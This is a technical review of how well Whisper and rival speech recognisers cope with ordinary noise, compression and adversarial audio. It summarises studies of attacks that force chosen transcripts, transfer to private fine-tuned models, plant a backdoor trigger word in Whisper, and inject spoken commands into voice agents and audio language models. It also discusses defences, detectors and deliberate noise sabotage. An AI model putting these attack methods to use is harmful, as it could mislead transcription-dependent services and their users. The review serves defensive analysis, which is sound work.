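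Li and colleagues passed each transcript to a search engine that matches text by meaning, and scored how close the relevant documents came to the top of the results, with 1 being perfect. From clean speech to 0 dB, this score fell by 0.087 with base and by 0.033 with large-v3, even though noise had multiplied their errors by similar factors. Across all five models, each extra point of WER lowered the score by between 0.007 and 0.010. The loss in search quality therefore followed the added points of WER much more closely than the ratio of noisy to clean errors, which is a good reason to pay more attention to points.

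The ratio is still useful to someone who has tested a model only in a quiet office. If large-v3 gets 3% of words wrong there, its error rate may not stay that low in a metro station.

### Turbo and distilled models

Turbo's shortened decoder saves a lot of time because the encoder runs once for each window of audio, while the decoder runs for every token. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) reports that turbo transcribed a test set in 47 minutes, while Whisper small took 65 minutes on the same graphics card. Turbo has more than three times as many parameters as small, but only four decoder layers compared with small's 12.

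Turbo is nearly as accurate as large-v3 on some ordinary recordings. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) reports a WER of 19.0% for both models on AMI's headset recordings. On LibriSpeech, turbo had 2.4% and large-v3 2.2%. The difference was larger on Common Voice, where turbo had 12.6% and large-v3 9.9%.

Heavy noise makes the difference much larger, at least in Sundanese. The table gives average WERs, in per cent, for models that Pranida and colleagues fine-tuned on clean or noisy speech. Moderate noise means levels from 20 dB down to 0 dB, and heavy noise means levels from −5 dB down to −20 dB.

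| Model and training | Clean | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium, clean training | 4.0 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| turbo, clean training | 4.8 | 9.8 | 160.4 |
| large-v3, clean training | 3.7 | 6.6 | 79.9 |
| medium, noisy training | 5.5 | 8.6 | 56.2 |
| turbo, noisy training | 6.2 | 8.6 | 65.4 |
| large-v3, noisy training | 4.1 | 5.9 | 41.4 |

In heavy noise, turbo's WER was about twice large-v3's after fine-tuning on clean audio, and still more than one and a half times large-v3's after fine-tuning on noisy audio. Since their encoders are the same size, the most likely cause is that turbo has fewer decoder layers. A deeper decoder may be better at using context to recover masked words, or less likely to insert text that nobody said. Medium, which has 24 decoder layers and slightly fewer parameters than turbo, also did better than turbo in heavy noise, but only after fine-tuning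 on noisy audio. These results come from fine-tuned models, so the gap between the released versions could be different in English.

Distilled models are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Distil-Whisper, for example, was trained on transcripts generated by Whisper. In *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, distil-large-v3 had a WER of 18.5% on AMI's headset recordings, slightly better than large-v3, but 13.7% on Common Voice, almost four points worse. Zolkepli points out that defects in Whisper can pass to models trained on its output, so a distilled model may have learned to produce some of Whisper's invented phrases.

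In the robustness comparison in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which tests recognisers on African-accented English, large-v3 had an average error rate of 33.8% and Distil-Whisper 34.0%. The test's three parts appear to concern silence, short recordings and intermittent silence, so the close result is weak evidence of how the models compare when noise covers speech. There is much less evidence on distilled models in controlled noise than on the original Whisper sizes.

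### Newer open recognisers

In Shah and colleagues' 2024 comparison, Whisper large-v2 was the most robust of the English models in ordinary conditions. It scored 13.0 (lower is better), compared with 15.0 for the best version of NVIDIA's Parakeet and 17.5 for NVIDIA's Canary, which led a popular accuracy leaderboard at the time. Canary was particularly weak against echo and changes in speed and pitch. Newer open models have since caught up with Whisper in noise, and some have overtaken it.

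Li and colleagues ran four other speech recognition models on the same English queries as Whisper. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is slightly larger than large-v3, had a higher WER on clean speech (4.49% against 3.33%) and at 10 dB (5.15% against 4.48%), but a lower one at 0 dB (6.98% against 7.75%). The WERs of GLM-ASR-Nano and Fun-ASR-Nano also rose by fewer points than that of large-v3, but they started higher and were still higher at 0 dB. In Chinese, Qwen3-ASR was much more accurate than large-v3 at every noise level, with a character error rate of 5.43% at 0 dB compared with 17.31%.

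Alibaba's models also did well in its own tests. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an internal test suite with difficult acoustic conditions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did better on it than the 0.6-billion one and had the lowest error rates on every Mandarin test. Alibaba chose the recordings, so Li and colleagues' comparison deserves more weight. In Chondhekar and colleagues' medical recordings, large-v3 again deteriorated the most of four systems as noise increased, followed by Parakeet. Google's Gemini and a model called Parrotlet-a were steadier.

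Across model families, a larger model can be less robust to noise than a smaller one. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) reports tests of these two NVIDIA models on LibriSpeech with added music and noise. At 10 dB, the WER was 2.29% for Canary and 2.15% for Parakeet, the smaller model. At −5 dB, it was 19.38% for Canary and 12.21% for Parakeet. Parakeet belongs to a family that includes transducers, which Shah and colleagues found were generally more robust to ordinary degradation than models with a Whisper-style decoder. Design and training data may both contribute to the difference.

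Better training can also improve robustness without a larger base model. *Mega-ASR* (2026) adapts Qwen3-ASR-1.7B using large amounts of simulated real-world acoustics. The adapted versions had lower average error rates than the original across three benchmarks covering noise and distant speech. Keeping the adaptation always on worked best for two of the benchmarks, while a system that first checked the audio quality to decide whether to use it did better on the third.

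Whisper still performs well in some comparisons. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*'s robustness test, large-v3 had a lower average WER (33.8%) than Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2 (40.9%), Mistral's Voxtral (43.5%) and IBM's Granite (45.9%). Whisper also covers 99 languages, more than many rivals. Canary-1B-v2 covers 25 European languages, on which its average WER is 8.1%, against 9.9% for large-v3. In September 2026, Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million monthly downloads of large-v3 from Hugging Face, compared with 568,000 for Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3.

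### Phones and compressed models

Phones and other small devices limit which Whisper model a developer can use. With 16 bits for each parameter, tiny takes up about 80 megabytes, base 150 and small 490, and these three are the practical choices for most phones. Medium needs about 1.5 gigabytes, turbo 1.6 and large 3.1, and transcription requires additional working memory. Medium and turbo can run on well-equipped recent phones, especially in compressed form, but large is better suited to a computer.

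Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each parameter with fewer bits. An 8-bit format can represent only 256 values, so the software chooses a step size s and stores a parameter w as the whole number nearest to w/s. Multiplying that number by s gives an approximation of w. A 4-bit format saves more space, but it can represent only 16 values, so the rounding errors are usually larger.

*Quantization for OpenAI's Whisper Models* (2025) tested 4-bit, 5-bit and 8-bit versions of Whisper with whisper.cpp, a program that can run the model on ordinary processors and phones. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, reduced its size by 45% and its delay by 19% while preserving accuracy on LibriSpeech, a collection of clean audiobook recordings. But Whisper has its largest margin for error on this kind of speech, so a small loss of precision could do more harm in noise.

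*Quantizing Whisper-small* (2025) suggests that compression may raise error rates more on difficult recordings. On LibriSpeech's more difficult test set, an 8-bit version of Whisper base had a word error rate (WER) of 14.72%, compared with 12.87% for the full-precision model. On the clean test set, their WERs were almost identical, at 5.10% and 5.08%. Both sets consist of audiobook recordings, though, and the experiment didn't add noise at controlled levels.

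For Whisper small, 8-bit precision was the most reliable choice. On an ordinary processor, one 8-bit method cut the time to transcribe ten seconds of speech from 1.21 seconds to 0.77, with only a small drop in accuracy. A 4-bit version was 69% smaller than the original and kept its accuracy on clean speech. A 3-bit version was 71% smaller but made more errors, particularly on difficult recordings.

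A developer who compresses Whisper for a phone should therefore measure its error rate in noise again, even if the clean rate hasn't changed. Choosing a larger model may matter more than keeping full precision. In Li and colleagues' test at 0 dB, the small model's error rate was less than half the tiny model's. By the same arithmetic, a 4-bit version of the small model would take up about 120 megabytes, not much more than the tiny model at 16 bits.

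## Ordinary noise and adversarial noise compared

Noise computed to make Whisper fail can degrade its transcription as much as white noise with 10,000 times the power. A model's performance in ordinary noise is also a poor guide to how well it resists such attacks. Training on noisy speech may give some protection, but far too little to cancel the attacker's advantage.

### Average-case and worst-case error

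Average-case error is the typical harm from ordinary noise of a given size, while worst-case error is the harm from the most damaging noise of that size. A drop of ink that falls on a printed contract by accident will probably land on blank paper or on a letter the reader can guess, but someone who wanted to change the contract could put the same drop over the word "not".

For a recording x and an added sound δ,

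Average-case error = mean of WER(x + δ) over random δ of a given power

Worst-case error = maximum of WER(x + δ) over every δ of that power or less

Tests with pub or traffic noise estimate the average error rate. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, because the attacker may not find the most damaging perturbation δ. A low error rate under attack can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

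A simplified calculation shows why adversarial noise can need far less power than white noise. Suppose that adding noise δ changes some score inside the model by w · δ, where w is a fixed list of n weights, one for each audio sample. The change is largest, at ‖w‖‖δ‖, when δ points in the same direction as w. White noise points in a random direction, so its typical effect is only ‖w‖‖δ‖/√n. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so white noise needs n times the power to have the same effect. A ten-second recording at Whisper's sampling rate has 160,000 samples, so the gap is about 52 dB. Whisper is far more complicated than a single weighted sum, but the calculation makes a power ratio in the thousands unsurprising.

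### The same damage with far less power

In 2022, Olivier and Raj measured the error rates of the original Whisper models with white noise at 0 dB and with adversarial noise at 40 dB. The table gives the word error rates of the multilingual models in per cent.

| Model | Clean | White noise at 0 dB | Adversarial noise at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| base | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
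| small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
| medium | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 |

The adversarial noise raised the error rate slightly more than the white noise did at every model size, even though it was 40 dB weaker. A 40 dB difference means it had 1/10,000 of the white noise's power and 1/100 of its amplitude.

The gap is probably even larger for everyday sounds, which tend to cause fewer errors than white noise. Large-v3's WER was only 7.75% in Li and colleagues' test with everyday noise at 0 dB. That test used a later model and different speech, but it suggests that everyday noise would have to be louder than the voice to cause as many errors as the attack.

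Small changes in noise level also affect the transcript much more when the noise is adversarial. Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 40 dB to 35 dB increased the large model's WER from 34.1% to 45.3%. Ordinary noise at either level would barely affect the transcript.

Random noise also can't make Whisper write a sentence an attacker chooses. Olivier and Raj made Whisper large write a fixed sentence unrelated to the recording in 14 of 17 attempts, and Whisper small in 9 of 17. These attacks needed more noise, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 dB for large. Olivier and Raj say they count only successes above 30 dB, which is hard to reconcile with that average, so the success rate for large may be too high by their own standard.

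Whisper's language detection was also vulnerable to adversarial noise. When noise at 45 dB made the medium model misidentify the language, its WER rose above 100% in Armenian and Lithuanian. Olivier and Raj also reused a single disturbance, at about 40 dB, on recordings they hadn't prepared it for, and it raised WER by 20 to 40 points in every language they tested.

### Limits of the 2022 test

The main comparison used only 75 LibriSpeech recordings of about 20 words each, or roughly 1,500 words in total, so the clean error rates of medium and large differ by only one or two mistakes. Olivier and Raj had full access to each model and, except for the reusable disturbance, had to compute new noise for every recording. They edited digital files, which is easier than attacking through a loudspeaker and a microphone.

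The small sample does not seem to have distorted the results. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) compared random and adversarial noise on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, using Whisper base, in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They capped how much either kind of noise could change any audio sample, with the cap set as a share of the recording's peak amplitude. The table gives WER in per cent.

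| Limit, as a share of the peak | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 0.01% | 5.28 | 6.75 |
| 0.1% | 5.21 | 38.46 |
| 0.5% | 5.51 | 76.78 |
| 1% | 5.60 | 82.09 |
| 2% | 6.14 | 95.52 |

With a limit of 0.5%, random noise added about a quarter of a percentage point to the error rate, while adversarial noise added 71.5 points.

Adversarial noise can have up to three times the power of random noise with the same limit. If the limit is ε, random values spread evenly between −ε and ε have an average power of ε²/3, while an attacker can push every sample to the limit, for a power of ε². But this difference can't explain the result, because random noise with a 2% limit raised WER only to 6.14%, even though it has at least five times the power of any attack with a 0.5% limit.

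### How much resistance carries over

If resistance to ordinary noise also protected against attacks, developers could judge a model's security from ordinary noise tests, which need far less computing than attack tests. Shah and colleagues' Speech Robust Bench includes two kinds of attack. One computes noise for a single recording, and the other uses the same noise on every recording. The table shows some of their English results. The second column is their difficulty-adjusted score for ordinary conditions, and the last two give the rise in WER under attack, in percentage points. Lower is better throughout.

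| Model | Clean WER (%) | Ordinary conditions (score) | Noise made for one recording | Same noise for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (transducer) | 5.9 | 15.0 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary | 6.0 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 15.4 | 56.6 | 3.7 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 33.6 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

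Wav2vec 2.0 large did worst in ordinary conditions but best against adversarial noise made for a single recording. Whisper base did worst against that noise but best against adversarial noise reused on every recording. A model's ranking under one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to its ranking under another.

Shah and colleagues found that models with lower clean WER tended to be more robust across all the models they tested, but the link was much weaker for attacks than for ordinary conditions. Among the nine English models in their main results, the correlation between clean WER and the rise in WER under recording-specific attacks is about −0.3, so the more accurate models did slightly worse, if anything.

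Part of wav2vec 2.0's advantage may come from its use of CTC, which ties the length of the transcript to the length of the audio, while Whisper's decoder can keep inserting text. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attack turned a Portuguese sentence about a late train into a subtitle credit followed by "thanks for watching". Attacks can evidently trigger the same stock phrases as silence does.

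CTC doesn't make a model safe, though. Both the released wav2vec 2.0 model and Whisper medium were useless in Nafez and colleagues' tests, which used louder adversarial noise (27 dB) than Olivier and Raj's. In Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, wav2vec 2.0 had WERs of 102% to 125%, and Whisper had WERs of 118% to 164%.

Olivier and Raj compared Whisper small with a conventional model trained only on LibriSpeech. Whisper small's WER was 37 points lower in white noise at 0 dB but less than two points lower under adversarial attack at 40 dB. The two models differ in more than their training data, so this isn't a controlled test of whether learning to handle noise also helps against attacks.

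### Training on noise gives partial protection

*Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) reports a more controlled experiment on four recognisers, none of them Whisper. One used wav2vec 2.0, one was a Transformer, and the other two were sequence-to-sequence models, which write text one token at a time. Each was trained in three ways on 100 hours of LibriSpeech: with the original recordings only, with speed changes of 5% in either direction, and with those speed changes plus background noise and echo.

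They then used their full access to each recogniser to try to make it write a chosen sentence for 300 recordings. The table compares the first and third kinds of training.

| Model | WER in ordinary noise (%): original → noisy training | Successful attacks (%): original → noisy training | Extra loudness the attacker needed (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4 → 5.1 | 100 → 100 | 0.0 |
| Sequence-to-sequence 1 | 19.5 → 11.5 | 88.3 → 74.0 | 3.3 |
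| Sequence-to-sequence 2 | 21.1 → 14.4 | 98.3 → 96.0 | 4.3 |
| Transformer | 19.9 → 18.9 | 100 → 100 | 1.4 |

The last column compares the loudest point of the adversarial noise with that of the speech. A positive number means the attacker had to use louder noise after the model had trained on noisy speech.

The best evidence that robustness to ordinary noise partly carries over to adversarial noise is that the two models that gained most in ordinary noise were also the two that became harder to attack. For the first sequence-to-sequence model, the attack success rate fell by 14 points even though the successful attacks used louder noise. Noisy training didn't make any of the four models much easier to attack.

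The protection was small, however. Even after training with noise, 74% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. The extra 3.3 to 4.3 dB is two to three times the noise power, while the attacker's advantage over white noise in Olivier and Raj's test was a factor of 10,000. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the comparison is rough.

Noise may not have been what helped in every case. With wav2vec 2.0, speed changes alone meant the attacker needed noise 5.8 dB louder, but combining them with noise and echo made no difference. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit may come from more varied training data of any kind. They recommend noisy training as a standard step, which is reasonable because it also helps in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't replace a defence against attacks.

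Training on adversarial noise can also make a model more robust to some ordinary degradation. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium on Polish, once in the usual way and once with adversarial noise in the training data. The usual version had a WER of 9.6% on clean speech, 12.9% in babble at 15 dB and 17.8% through a mobile phone codec. The version trained on adversarial noise had WERs of 12.0%, 13.2% and 15.6% in the same conditions. It made fewer errors on phone audio. In babble its error rate rose less but was still slightly higher, because it started from a higher rate on clean speech.

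### Adding random noise as a defence

Resistance to ordinary noise can also help indirectly against adversarial noise, by making a model better suited to randomised smoothing. This defence adds Gaussian noise to every recording before recognition. The model then receives a random variation of the attacker's recording, so its error depends more on the average over nearby versions than on the worst of them. The defence only works if the model can still recognise speech through the added noise, which is why Olivier and Raj expected it to suit Whisper.

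The table gives Whisper base's WER, in per cent, at two strengths of added noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Defence | No attack | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

The weaker noise was better in all three conditions. Under the 35 dB attack, it brought the base model's error rate below the unprotected large model's 45.3%. But it made the base model less accurate on clean speech than the unprotected tiny model, which had a WER of 5.8%.

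Whether the defence lowers the overall error rate depends on how often attacks happen. If p is the share of equally long recordings that carry the 35 dB attack, the two options have the same average WER when

3.4(1 − p) + 90.3p = 9.6(1 − p) + 35.6p

which gives p ≈ 0.10. A captioning service that faces fewer attacks than one recording in ten would make more errors overall with smoothing. For a filter that looks for banned speech, missing the few attacked recordings may matter more than the average, so smoothing could still be worthwhile.

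Larger models would probably lose less accuracy, since they handle white noise better, but Olivier and Raj tested the defence only on the base model. Smoothing can also come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for disturbances below a certain size. Olivier and Raj measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared sample values, and other attacks can fall outside the guarantee.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows that adding noise to the sound itself protects against different disturbances than adding it to features computed from the sound, so two systems with the same guaranteed limit may offer different protection. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that shaping the added noise, instead of making it equally strong in every direction,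 can improve certified results by up to 10 percentage points. This result is for models that hold spoken conversations, so the gain for Whisper could differ.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies often fine-tune a public recogniser and keep the new version private, but attackers no longer need access to that version to disrupt it. Nafez and colleagues computed noise using only the public models and tested it on fine-tuned versions, including versions of Whisper medium and turbo. The noise raised average WER across four models and three languages from 16.4% to 92.6%. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB, it had about 20 times the power of Olivier and Raj's 40 dB noise, but only a five-hundredth of the power of the speech.

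Their main contribution is a training method that exposes the private model to noise computed using the public one. It lowered the average WER under attack to 27.8% but raised the clean WER to 18.9%. By the same calculation as for smoothing, this defence lowers the overall error rate if attacks affect more than about 4% of recordings.

The protection weakens as the attacker learns more about the private model. The table shows the WER of the protected Whisper medium model as a percentage.

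| What the attacker has | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| The public model and the training method | 44.1 | 44.7 |
| The private model itself | 57.5 | 58.3 |

Ordinary noise reduction is a weaker defence against adversarial noise than a method designed to remove it. When Nafez and colleagues ran attacked Portuguese speech through the noise-reduction program CleanUNet before giving it to a fine-tuned Whisper medium, the model's WER fell from 83.6% to 62.5%. A method designed for adversarial noise reduced the WER to 54.4%, but raised it on clean speech from 12.5% to 29.4%.

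Noise-reduction programs can also be attacked. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, made four of them turn speech into gibberish by adding noise that listeners generally couldn't hear. One was FRCRN, which Huo and colleagues had tested with Whisper. The attacks worked even on nearly clean recordings, so a program that removes ordinary noise very well can still lack a reliable defence against adversarial noise. Schwarzer and colleagues had full access to each program, and noise computed for one didn't work on another. Adding Gaussian noise gave partial protection here too.

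Compression looked more promising until the attacks improved. Prescott and colleagues passed recordings through neural codecs, which use a trained network to compress and rebuild speech. With adversarial noise limited to 0.1% of the peak, a codec called Mimi cut Whisper base's WER from 38.5% to 8.9%. They then raised the limit to 0.5% and used a standard attack that takes the codec into account. WER was only about 7% with three codecs, which looked like strong protection.

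That result is suspicious, because an attacker with more information and a looser limit should do at least as much damage. Prescott and colleagues found that the standard attack made little progress through the codec. A better attack produced substantially higher error rates at strong and moderate compression settings, and largely removed the advantage of the settings that had looked best.

Training against known attacks has a similar weakness. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested Whisper small after four kinds of adversarial training. The training cut the WER under one older attack from 61.1% to between 8.1% and 9.8%, but another older attack still caused WERs of 30% to 39%. On clean audio, the trained versions had WERs of about 5.8%, compared with 4.75% for the original model.

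A newer attack, which doesn't simply add quiet noise to the recording, caused a WER of 75.4% on the original model and 67% to 71% on the trained versions. Liao and colleagues computed all these attacks on the original Whisper small, so an attacker with access to a trained version could probably cause more errors.

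## What the baseline means for deployed systems

Developers need a baseline to measure the harm from an attack, predict how many false alarms an attack detector will raise, and decide when a voice agent should ask before acting.

### Measuring an attack in the same room

An attack played through a loudspeaker reaches Whisper along with the room's echo and noise and any distortion from the equipment. To isolate the attack's contribution, researchers can replay the original recording in the same way:

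damage from the attack = WER(attacked audio, replayed) − WER(original audio, replayed)

Liao and colleagues ran this control for their newer attack. They played 100 English utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and re-recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for the original audio and 78.23% for the adversarial audio, so the attack added about 71 percentage points.

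The room was evidently easy for speech recognition, so the control made little difference. It would matter far more in a meeting room, where large-v2 had a WER of 36.4% on AMI's distant microphone. If an attack there raised the WER to 78%, it would account for only about 42 of those points.

Liao and colleagues' attack rebuilds the speech with a vocoder, a network that turns a description of speech back into sound, and this may account for part of the 71 points. When they rebuilt digital recordings without trying to cause errors, WER was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the originals, so the rebuilding probably explains only a couple of points. The replay test covered few speakers, devices and acoustic conditions, so it shows that the attack can work after replay but not how often it would.

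A rise in WER can also understate an attack. *GhostWord* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a trigger sound makes the model replace one chosen word with another. In a small office, with the loudspeaker about 1.5 metres from the microphone, the WER of a tampered Whisper medium model rose by only 10.5 points, from 11.3% on clean speech to 21.8% under attack, but the attack succeeded 89.2% of the time. If the chosen word is the name of the person receiving a payment, the success rate matters much more than the WER.

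*Room for Error* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have neglected how a room's geometry affects an attack and how easily people could detect it. In a simulation with more than eight million attack evaluations on Whisper and wav2vec, taking acoustics into account increased WER by up to 94.5% in relative terms, enough to raise a WER of 40% to 78%. Typical effects are presumably smaller, but the result suggests that tests without realistic acoustics can underestimate attacks.

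Cullen and colleagues also propose two forms of signal-to-noise ratio, to separate how well an attack works at the microphone from how noticeable it is at its source. One number isn't enough because sound gets quieter with distance. If the level drops 6 dB with each doubling of distance, ignoring reflections, a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone and four metres from the nearest person is 18 dB quieter where that person is than at the microphone.

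### When the room weakens the attack

A noisy or echoing room can also protect a system, because it distorts the attacker's sound along with the speech. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports attacks that did far worse in a real office than in simulation. Most versions never produced the exact phrase the attacker wanted. One version, prepared for reverberation times of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, succeeded 8.4% of the time, probably because the office's reverberation time was in that range.

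Recording an attack through the air can also make it easier to remove. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tests noise that makes a language model with audio input write "Hey Qwen". As a digital file, the noise still worked every time after small changes to the sampling rate, and 70% of the time after full noise reduction. After an iPhone recorded the noise through the air, either kind of processing stopped it every time. The noise was not designed to survive this processing, and an attacker who planned for it might do better.

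The attacker's position also affects the success rate. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) covers spoken commands injected while someone else is talking to a voice agent. With the source half a metre from the microphone, average success fell from 69% when it was directly in front to 28% when it was at a right angle. Some combinations of model and attack still worked about half the time at the right angle.

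Background noise gives uneven protection. *AS2T* (2022) simulates playing attacks over the air to systems that identify a speaker by voice. As white noise increased from 20 dB to 0 dB, the attacks' success rate fell from 69.7% to 1.3%. With a babble of voices it fell only from 99.8% to 73.4%, so a crowded café might offer much less protection than the white-noise result suggests. Echo doesn't reliably help either. When *Imperio* (2019) compared attacks on an older speech recogniser in three rooms, they worked best in the lecture room, which had the longest reverberation time.

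These results give good reason not to treat attack success rates on digital files as estimates of real-world risk, but they don't justify relying on a noisy room for security. Noise mainly protects against attacks that need exact words, while an attacker who only wants a useless transcript benefits from every error the room adds. Adding noise on purpose also has a drawback, as it does in randomised smoothing. Schwarzer and colleagues found that it protected noise-reduction programs only at levels that also harmed the programs' normal performance.

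### Plain noise as sabotage

Someone who wants to disable speech recognition doesn't need to compute adversarial noise. A loudspeaker playing crowd noise may be enough. Adversarial noise can cause as many errors as white noise with a ten-thousandth of the power, but this matters only to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

Placing the loudspeaker close to the microphone makes this easier. Suppose the loudspeaker is half a metre from the microphone and the person speaking is two metres from it. If the two are equally loud at the same distance, the noise reaches the microphone 12 dB stronger than the voice. In Pranida and colleagues' Sundanese test, large-v3 already had a WER of 79.1% when the noise was 10 dB stronger than the speech.

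Long non-speech sounds can make Whisper invent text even when they come only before or after the words. Barański and colleagues compare the effect to an "accidental" adversarial attack, and an attacker could use the same sounds deliberately.

Intent is hard to prove when ordinary noise causes the errors. Noise computed for a particular model is strong evidence that somebody planned an attack, but an engine running outside a window could be deliberate or accidental. Interference that recurs at the same point in a process, such as whenever a caller reads out a code, would be more suspicious than interference in any single recording.

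The harm depends on what the software does with an unusable transcript. If a moderation filter publishes every recording whose transcript contains no banned words, it will publish hateful recordings that are too noisy to transcribe. If it sends unclear recordings to human reviewers instead, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers with noisy uploads. A voice-controlled lock that ignores unclear commands stays secure but may keep its owner out. An emergency line can't safely ignore a call or guess what the caller said, so it needs a person to take over.

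### False alarms from attack detectors

Some detectors look for signs that the recogniser is having difficulty transcribing the audio. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) measures how the recogniser spreads its probability over possible tokens, since attacks tend to make it less certain. Ordinary noise can also make it less certain and so cause false alarms, which are a serious problem when attacks are rare because they can outnumber the real detections.

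In this example, a service receives 100,000 clips, of which 10 contain an attack and 5,000 are noisy but harmless. The detection and false-alarm rates below are illustrative.

| Clips | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Noisy but harmless | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Clean and harmless | 94,990 | 1% | 950 |

The detector raises about 1,950 false alarms for 9.5 true ones, so about one alarm in 206 is real. Noisy clips make up 5% of the audio but cause just over half the false alarms.

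Catching every attack would barely help, because it would add only half a true alarm on average. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless clip in 10,500. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same argument about software that detects intruders in computer systems. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare real attacks are. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred.

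The assumed 20% rate for noisy clips is realistic in some places. *Piggybacking on Perception* includes a detector that separates the voices in a recording and checks whether they are consistent. The table shows how often the detector flagged harmless instructions with different background noises from the DEMAND library.

| Background | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|
| Station | 0.0 |
| Street traffic | 0.5 |
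| Bus | 1.0 |
| Park | 1.5 |
| Cafeteria | 14.0 |
| Office meeting | 35.0 |

The false alarm rates are high in the cafeteria and the meeting because the detector can mistake other people's conversation for injected commands. Where the measured rates are low, the true rates may be higher, because each measurement comes from only 200 clips. A detector with a true rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 200 clips.

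Pizarro and colleagues' detector did well against attacks meant to produce a chosen transcript. Given one attacked and one harmless clip picked at random, it ranked the attacked clip as more suspicious 99% of the time when the harmless clip was clean and 97% when it was noisy. Attacks meant only to garble the transcript were harder to detect. With thresholds set to catch at least half of these attacks, different versions of the detector also flagged an average of 15% to 49% of clean, harmless clips.

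When a detector mistakes harmless audio for an attack, its alarm may still be a useful sign that the transcript is wrong. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that a small speech-command recogniser correctly identified 92.7% of the harmless clips its detector passed, but only 40.4% of those the detector wrongly flagged. A voice agent could therefore respond to an alarm by asking the user to repeat the request, which makes sense whether the cause was an attack or ordinary noise.

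### Why commands fail sooner than WER suggests

A WER of 5% sounds low, but a command can fail because of one wrong word. If each word is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a command of n words survives intact with probability

P(intact) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A ten-word command is transcribed correctly about 60% of the time when the word error rate (WER) is 5%, and about 11% of the time when it is 20%. These figures treat WER as the chance of getting each word wrong and ignore inserted words, which can also spoil a command.

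Real errors tend to cluster, because a slammed door or a mumbled phrase affects several neighbouring words. At the same WER, clustering leaves more commands free of errors. If a WER of 20% came entirely from getting every word wrong in one command out of five, 80% of commands would be transcribed correctly, instead of the 11% expected if errors were independent.

Pizarro and colleagues' figures show that noise can concentrate errors in fewer sentences than expected. On 100 short English clips, one of their recognisers, a Transformer but not Whisper, had a WER of 3.10% and made at least one mistake in 20% of sentences. With added noise, its WER rose to 11.87%. If the errors had stayed as spread out as before, about 59% of sentences would have contained a mistake, but only 44% did. Most of their other recognisers showed a smaller effect, and one showed none.

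Errors in separate details can cluster too. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests how well voice agents collect information such as names and codes from callers. In calls with three details to collect, the agents got each one right 75% of the time. If the errors were independent, the agents would have got all three right in 42% of calls. They did so in 53%, so almost half of the calls still failed.

Short commands aren't always safer, although the formula also implies that they are. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested utterances of fewer than six words in *Back to Basics*, the paper that introduced Boson AI's WildASR benchmark. Large-v3's WER on the English ones was 39.8%, compared with 4.2% on longer read sentences. The short clips came from a different collection, so their length may not explain the whole gap. But a word like "stop" or "next" gives the decoder very little sound and no context.

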